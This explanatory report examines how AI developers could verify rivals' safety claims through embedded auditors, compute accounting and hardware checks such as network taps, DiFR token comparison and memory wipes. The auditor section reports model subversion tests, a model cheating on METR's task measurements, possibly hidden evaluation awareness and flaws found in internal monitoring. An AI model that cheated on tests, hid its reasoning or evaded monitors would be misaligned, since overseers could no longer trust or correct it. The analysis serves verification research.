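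| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing verifiable claims. Apollo will assess four: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is harder to trust if the fourth is false, because monitoring that misses a model's covert reasoning could also miss its attempts at subversion.

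OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. A competitor may therefore learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

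UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the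 criticism and OpenAI's response.

The most serious objection for a competitor, raised by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine model behaviour and test quality. A rival deciding whether to hold back would also want to know whether OpenAI delays a release when its own rules require it to.

### Reasons to doubt an auditor

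Developers choose their auditors and may refuse further access to one that offends them. Money is the most visible part of this dependence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It has other funding, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI previously paid assessors or subsidized their compute, without tying payment to the results, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarized the policy.

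Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is harder to judge by these criteria than METR because it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. It sells services built on Claude to its own clients, under a partnership that the two companies announced in December 2025. According to thezvi, The Information reported that Goodfire's host, OpenAI, had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

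An auditor that turns down fees still needs companies to give it access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with four companies, METR acknowledges that its wish for good working relationships affected the pilot's design, including an option for companies to leave silently, and made it slower to contest redactions. Some supporting details were removed from the text without any note to readers. A competitor should therefore not assume that an audit report without a redaction notice is complete, or that a company missing from one never took part.

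Developers can also influence the wording of a report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's published summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters. The researchers said their main conclusions remained.

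METR has nonetheless reached conclusions that its hosts can't have wanted. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. According to the updated review, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In November it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models had been low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Unfavourable findings like these are probably the best evidence that METR's favourable ones are informative.

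An audit also depends on whether the developer's staff can speak freely. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticized the November pilot for making it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them much more. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell an assessor, which would make interviews less informative to a rival.

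Competing developers have an additional concern, which is that an auditor working for both could leak one's information to the other. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a closed group (METR, 2026). The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. A ban would reduce the risk of leaks, but two developers with different auditors would then have to ask whether both auditors applied the same standard.

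Evaluators are also very small compared with the companies they examine. Anthropic likened its arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Small teams can still find faults. In three weeks, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But a team that size can't examine enough of a company to show that no serious faults remain.

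### The legal push

No auditor can force a developer to open its records. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September 2026, commits them to independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and, according to RBC-Ukraine, gives no clear instructions on how to conduct the reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore both cite the accord to support programmes that give evaluators very different access, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* shows in OpenAI's case. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

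California legislators have tried to regulate AI auditors and the incentives to hire them. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would give the developers of certified models a defence in some civil lawsuits. That would reward developers for passing an audit, but also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier.

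Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke accreditation. They also want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. A common standard would help rivals because passing an audit would mean roughly the same thing at each company. A state law could not establish such a standard between American and Chinese developers.

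### What a clean report is worth

Suppose an assessor reports that it found no sign of subversion in a developer's largest training run. A rival can reasonably conclude that the assessor looked, that the faults it knew how to find were probably absent or rare in that run, and that the developer was willing to have the run examined. The report should raise the rival's confidence more if a careless developer would have been unlikely to receive the same one.

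It is difficult to estimate how much an outside auditor can tell a developer's rivals, because the science of evaluation is still immature. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's cheating. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo cautioned that the lower figure could mean either that the model was less aware of the tests or that its awareness had become harder to see. A competitor who reads only that the model behaved well in testing cannot tell which explanation is correct.

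A report on one run also doesn't cover the developer's other runs. The auditor usually starts from a list of systems supplied by the developer, which could hide a project by leaving it off the list. To find the omission, someone would have to know how many chips the developer has and how it has used them.

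## How does compute accounting work, and what does it miss?

Compute accounting can expose a project that a developer didn't declare, because inspectors start from the chips rather than the developer's list of projects. If they can match almost every hour the chips ran to declared work, too few hours remain for a large secret project.

### Why count chips?

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because owners can deny people access to their chips and inspectors can measure what the chips can do.

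Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories produce leading AI chips.

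Large groups of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Ten thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

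### From the factory to the accounts

Under compute accounting, a chip's maker would record its serial number when it leaves the factory, and each later owner would register the chip and its location. Owners would also declare their sites and what each one contains. To account for chips bought before the registry opened, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with the declared sites. Foreign inspectors could check these declarations against satellite images and electricity data.

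Inspectors then check that the chips are where the registry lists them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, could do this. An inspector can visit and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the records. A cheaper method is to pick chips at random from the registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Chips can also reply to timed signals from servers at known locations, although an owner might distort the timing by rerouting the traffic.

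Random sampling works well for detecting the removal of registered chips. If 5% of them have secretly left the country, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that the owner cannot produce. But sampling from the registry cannot detect chips that were never registered.

Next, owners log which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, calculate each customer's use from these logs and check the total against the hours billed. The companies would report twice a year, which may be too slow to deter cheating in a short race.

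Finally, inspectors check the logs against the declared work. They might re-run some jobs or use devices that show what a chip was doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a data centre's traffic and later matching declared jobs to the recording, but leaves the problem of undeclared compute to other work.

Much of this system does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing chips, and Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing an American registry in 2026.

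### The arithmetic

The calculation itself is simple:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds of running time

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

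If a state holds one million such chips and declares 95% of them, the 50,000 it hides could complete the same run in about 58 days. An inspector could therefore verify everything the state declared and still miss a run at the limit.

Besides hiding chips, a developer might conceal work on chips it has declared. At the speed in these examples, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A fleet of 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors must account for about 92% of those hours to rule out a concealed run of that size. For a fleet of a million chips, they must account for more than 99%.

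The share of peak performance that chips achieve is harder to check than the number of chips. When nobody can measure it directly, Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating it from power use or assuming a standard value. An owner of 20,000 chips who reports 25% when the true figure is 40% hides 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, almost a whole run at the limit. Inspectors could assume the highest plausible share instead, but honest developers would then appear closer to the limit than they are. The rule must also specify a number format, since an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

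### How much compute is there to account for?

The million chips in the example are a small part of the world's stock, which the research institute Epoch AI puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the total at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

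Many developers rent their chips, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five developers in December 2025. The last column below shows the formula's result for each fleet, assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilization.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time for the whole fleet to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
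|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 40 hours |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 44 hours |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 58 hours |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 70 hours |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 113 hours |

The range for Google DeepMind spans about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, thirty times the number of hidden chips in the example. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the institute corrected an error that had inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, around 5%. A million H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. Estimates from public sources are therefore far too rough to show compliance with a limit of that size. To show it, developers would have to open their own records, which would also give rivals a better idea of how they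 compare.

The uncertainty about China is greater still. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up several sources:

- about 460,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese buyers purchased legally from foreign companies
- 452,000 that smugglers brought in
- 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers
- just over a million that Chinese users could reach remotely in other countries

The total is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk separately estimated nearly the same figure from the needs of Chinese models, but claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

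### Which parts of the job are feasible?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and sort the proposed methods by three tasks. One task is to prevent monitored chips from doing forbidden work, using inspectors, cameras, measurements and re-runs of declared jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because inspectors can have a site's power cut if they can't resolve a doubt. Another task is to ensure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. They expect this to work too, since there are few factories to watch and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

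The remaining task, finding existing chips that nobody declared, becomes much harder as sites get smaller. Analysts can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents from its cooling equipment in satellite images, because it fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and very few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 might use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits inside a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

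Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centers, because a constant load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and an owner who generates power on site may not appear in the records at all. If the owner is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals limit the compute used in a training run, with maximums from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. The table shows how long hidden sites would take to reach different limits, again assuming they run at 40% of peak.

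| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

If the limit were 10²⁷, inspectors could probably ignore sites too small to spot from space, but a limit of 10²⁴ would require them to find sites that look like supermarkets.

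*How to Catch a GPU* leaves out gaming chips and ordinary processors, legal and commercial obstacles, and what should happen after someone detects a violation. It also does not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This is a serious omission because a registry run by the Chinese government would not reassure the US government unless Americans could test it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

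Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conclude that inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. A state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating could probably hide 5,000 H100s, which need about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Most data centres also have little to do with AI, and some run classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to inspect.

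They judge that a registry backed by physical inspections could be ready within a year if governments made it a high enough priority. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years. Nvidia has since begun developing location software, according to Avellar and Grunewald. But software designed to catch smugglers may not withstand tampering by a state that has physical possession of the chips.

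### Chips that have already disappeared

The best evidence about untracked chips comes from smuggling to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end of the range is fairly well supported.

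A single case can change these estimates considerably. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the allegation that the men arranged orders worth $2.5 billion through a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million of servers went to China. After the charges, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

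The indictment also describes an attempt to deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly filled a site with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, because matching serial numbers may be copies.

Other evidence suggests that smugglers use many routes. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit networks, identified direct purchases by universities and research institutes as another likely route. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding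 that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

Smugglers hide chips from the American government, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them if it joined an agreement. Inspectors would have little to check that declaration against, because the manufacturer's sales records would list the wrong buyer.

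Even a correctly registered chip may serve a user in another country. A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and only the cloud company's records would show who used them. Customers could also divide a large job among several cloud companies to keep each part below a reporting limit. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that the companies share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

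### One training run at many sites

A state that cannot hide one large data centre might hide several small ones. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites of 5,000, which exchange results over long-distance networks. They think a government determined to cheat would gladly pay 30% more to do this. If the increase came entirely from extra computing, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 38 days instead of 29.

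Developers already train some models across several data centres, but Scher and Thiergart had only small-scale evidence for training over slow connections. To be safe, inspectors would have to monitor much smaller sites. The draft treaty would apply to sites with the equivalent of 16 H100s or more, which would include many university departments and small companies.

Cheats might also try to use monitored sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that their secret sites would be small, so they would want to run some of their forbidden work on large declared ones. This would give inspectors another chance to catch them, provided that the declared sites contain most of the world's chips.

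### Limits that go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train it in 32 days instead of 289.

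Scher and Thiergart estimate that the chips' computing speed per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years, a site drawing the same 10 megawatts would be about 2.6 times as fast, which would cut the 32 days to 13. A hidden site could therefore become much more dangerous without becoming easier to detect.

The threefold figure may now be too low, because METR found that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before, although it did not attribute the whole change to better methods. Chip supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a constant share of those chips escapes the registry, hidden compute grows at the same rate.

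Regulators could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring more developers under the rules and require inspectors to find smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that the problem is less serious if a rule is meant to cover only the most capable models of the day. Developers with the most compute can use the better methods too, so they will probably stay ahead. A limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability will go out of date much faster.

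### Capability gained after pre-training

Limits on training often focus on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. A developer can stay under such a limit and then improve the model through reinforcement learning. The draft treaty addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on training that builds on an existing model.

That limit would be difficult to check because reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, the ordinary running of a model. The model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. These attempts require much the same computation as answering customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If half of a fleet the size of OpenAI's served customers for a year at 40% of peak performance, it would perform about 1.1 ×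 10²⁸ FLOP. Mislabelling 1% of that work would be enough to hide 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. A training limit does not cover this. A full account of the developer's compute would include the extra hours, but would record them as permitted use.

Even a perfectly accurate compute total measures only how much work the chips did, not whether that work was safe. Two developers could each train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only one might test its model for dangerous abilities before release. Some of the worst uses may also take little compute. Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone developing weapons of mass destruction might need so little compute that they could get it from domestic suppliers or smugglers.

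## How can hardware show what a data centre has run?

Compute accounting relies on logs that the chip owner writes. An owner could log a forbidden training run as ordinary work for customers, and the chip-hours would still add up. To catch this, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed, and the owner must not be able to rewrite it afterwards.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to get such evidence for large training runs. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, change throughout training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a training record detailed enough to show how the run produced those weights. Inspectors would later retrieve the snapshots from a sample of chips and check that each one fits a run the developer declared.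 A snapshot that fits no declared run would suggest a hidden one.

The proposal does not cover consumer devices. It depends on tracking the chip supply chain, since a developer could otherwise train on chips that nobody inspects. It also needs a reliable way to detect false training records, because a developer might construct one to fit the snapshots. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

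### Evidence from inside and outside the chip

Some chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about their identity or the software they are running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs the fingerprint with the key. A checker can confirm the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

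*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that chip features like this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, although insecure chips might first have to be replaced. But a checker has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip report a false location. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions of these features offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the largest models.

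Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. An analog sensor records a physical quantity such as power use, which gives a rougher picture of the work but reveals fewer secrets. A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

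They also favour a simpler device that limits how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could enforce the limit without seeing any code, although they would need physical access to the site.

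The most detailed check is recomputation, in which a trusted cluster re-runs a sample of the declared work and checks whether the results match. The cluster must be in a place where neither side fears that the other will steal its secrets or falsify the results, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### One check from start to finish

Suppose an operator declares that a data centre only answers customers' questions, using an approved model. The steps below follow *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

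1. The operator declares which model it is running and the settings that affect the model's answers.
2. Network taps copy all traffic entering and leaving the data centre and compute hashes of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The checker receives only the hashes and their times, while the operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the checker chooses some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
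4. The operator loads that data into a trusted cluster with no outside connection. The cluster computes the hashes again, and a mismatch means that the operator's copy differs from the original traffic.
5. The cluster puts the recorded questions to the declared model and compares the answers with the recorded ones. It then discloses only what the two sides agreed in advance.

The operator commits to the whole record before it knows which parts the checker will choose, so it can't prepare honest records for the sample alone. Once the data is in the trusted cluster, software could also screen it for banned uses. Cankaya considers banned use the hardest violation to detect, because the operator might be running an approved model.

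*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* aims to use taps at the edge of a data centre to make it infeasible to get the results of secret work out, though the taps do not stop the work itself. An operator might hide messages in permitted traffic, so the device that contains the tap also evens out message timing and overwrites parts of messages that carry no necessary information. Some of the replacements have to be random, and either side could hide a message in random numbers that it chose alone. Each side therefore commits to a number before both reveal theirs, and the device uses a combination of the two.

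The design depends on guards or sensors to catch any connection that bypasses the taps. It also requires a lot of storage, because when a model sends its answer to a customer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the formatting adds about 200 bytes to each token. A data centre that produced a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes of formatting a day, in addition to the text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* specifies a device that nobody had yet built, and estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

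### When honest answers don't match

The comparison in the last step is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different outputs across 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

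Their method, DiFR, measures whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. To choose each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the operator and the checker start from the same random seed, they add exactly the same noise. The checker then calculates:

difference = highest score − score of the token the operator reported

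Suppose the checker's highest score is 7.42, and the token the operator reported scores 7.40. The difference of 0.02 could easily be rounding. If the reported token scores 3.10, the difference is 4.32, and a different model or a changed setting is more likely. One token is weak evidence, so the checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest operators' machines.

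With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect that a provider had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each, which makes the model cheaper to run. With 300 tokens, the compressed model's output looked more suspicious than the original model's in over 99.9% of comparisons.

Smaller changes are harder to detect when the two sides use different chips. With the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary differences between two generations of Nvidia chips made it hard to notice a slight increase in the randomness of its answers. The method worked much better when both sides used H200 chips. Rival states may therefore have to choose between identical chips, which would allow a more precise comparison, and chips from separate suppliers, which would not require both sides to trust the same manufacturer.

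Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version that compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detects 4-bit compression from just two tokens, but it can only show that the model could have processed a piece of text. The operator might have produced the text some other way and run it through the approved model afterwards, so the checker still needs the token comparison to establish that the model generated it.

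Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the checker already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once. This is often three to five times as fast, so re-running 1% of a data centre's answers would take between 0.2% and 0.33% of the computing that produced them all. The saving applies to answering questions, and DiFR does not cover training. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, might one day replace recomputation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it could cover training too. By one estimate, however, a 2024 system would have needed about 41 days to prove a single answer of 2,000 tokens.

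### How many samples are enough?

If a share f of the record is false, and the checker draws n entries at random, the chance of drawing at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 300 samples, the checker has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 1% of the record, but only a 26% chance if the operator falsified 0.1%. A 95% chance of catching the smaller falsification takes about 3,000 samples. The size of the record makes almost no difference, so the checker needs about as many samples for a data centre that answers a billion questions as for one that answers a million.

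A small false share of the record can still matter in a large fleet. If a million H100-class chips ran at 40% of peak performance for a year, and each entry in the record covered the same amount of computing, a concealed training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 0.8% of the record. A sample of 300 entries would include part of that run 91% of the time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 0.08%, and the chance of sampling any of it would fall to 21%.

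These figures assume that the checker recognizes every false entry it draws. If 1% of entries are false and the checker recognizes only half of those it draws, its chance of catching at least one in 300 samples falls from 95% to 78%.

The longer cheating continues, the more likely the checker is to catch it. If an operator keeps falsifying 0.1% of its record, a checker that draws 300 fresh samples a month has a 59% chance of catching it within three months and a 97% chance within a year. That may be too slow in a short race, and the checker would then need to draw the larger sample at the start.

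More samples also produce more false alarms. If each honest entry has a 0.1% chance of failing the comparison, an audit of 300 entries has a 26% chance of at least one failure even when nobody has cheated. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not reveal its cause, which might be deliberate evasion, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the checking software. Excusing every failure as a fault would deter nobody, so Cankaya wants governments to measure how often honest systems fail and to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

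The formula covers only work that appears in the record. To show that the chips did nothing else, inspectors need other evidence, such as power measurements or a memory wipe. In a memory wipe, the operator overwrites everything a server has stored, including any hidden model or data, and proves that none of it remains.

### What researchers expect to be able to build

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. The first three are chip features, network taps and analog sensors. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper draws on 18 expert interviews and considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

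The paper gives at least one plausible way to deal with every obstacle it identifies, but concludes that cheats could probably get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. For network taps, engineers would have to show from the data exchanged between chips that a cluster ran only the declared work. For power sensors, they would have to predict how much power an efficient version of that work should use. Both sides would also need small clusters they could guard together, and a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design.

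Governments could introduce the layers that rely on people much sooner. But a whistleblower programme works only if someone who knows about the cheating is willing to report it, and a state may be able to keep a secret project within a small, loyal group.

In an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues give a similar timeline. They judge rules on data-centre computing unverifiable today, but expect them to be verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their main scheme would put specially built verification hardware in data centres and send the evidence to a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. Their five-year forecast is more impressive because it rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites and that the rules cover secret military work. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even after five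 years.

Cankaya hopes to install a monitoring system in weeks or months, using components already on sale, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya's draft relies on guards and inspections to protect the equipment, so governments would not have to wait years for engineers to develop devices that can withstand tampering by themselves. But they would have to let foreign monitors into their data centres.

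### The first pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these designs into working systems. One is the engineering firm Amodo Design, which is still building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It describes the pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools.

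Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, draws on initial experiments with H200s and estimates that wiping a server with the newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to overwrite. Without the disks and other permanent storage, it would take about 43 minutes. Either a 24-hour wipe once a month or a 43-minute wipe every day would take up about 3% of the server's working time. The shorter wipe would leave the disks unchecked, so inspectors would have to remove them or monitor them in some other way.

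The second company, Lucid Computing, is a startup. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, where engineers will add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. They will test claims about where the chips are, whether they are doing the declared work, and which model they have loaded. A device inside the cluster will compare signed reports from the chips with power and network measurements, then issue a receipt. The first version measures network traffic without recording its contents, so it reveals less than Amodo's approach but cannot re-run customers' requests. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation.

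The institute will try to defeat the system. It writes its own test plan, which Lucid cannot review in advance, and both have agreed to publish unfavourable results. A competitor therefore has more reason to believe the findings than if Lucid had tested its own equipment.

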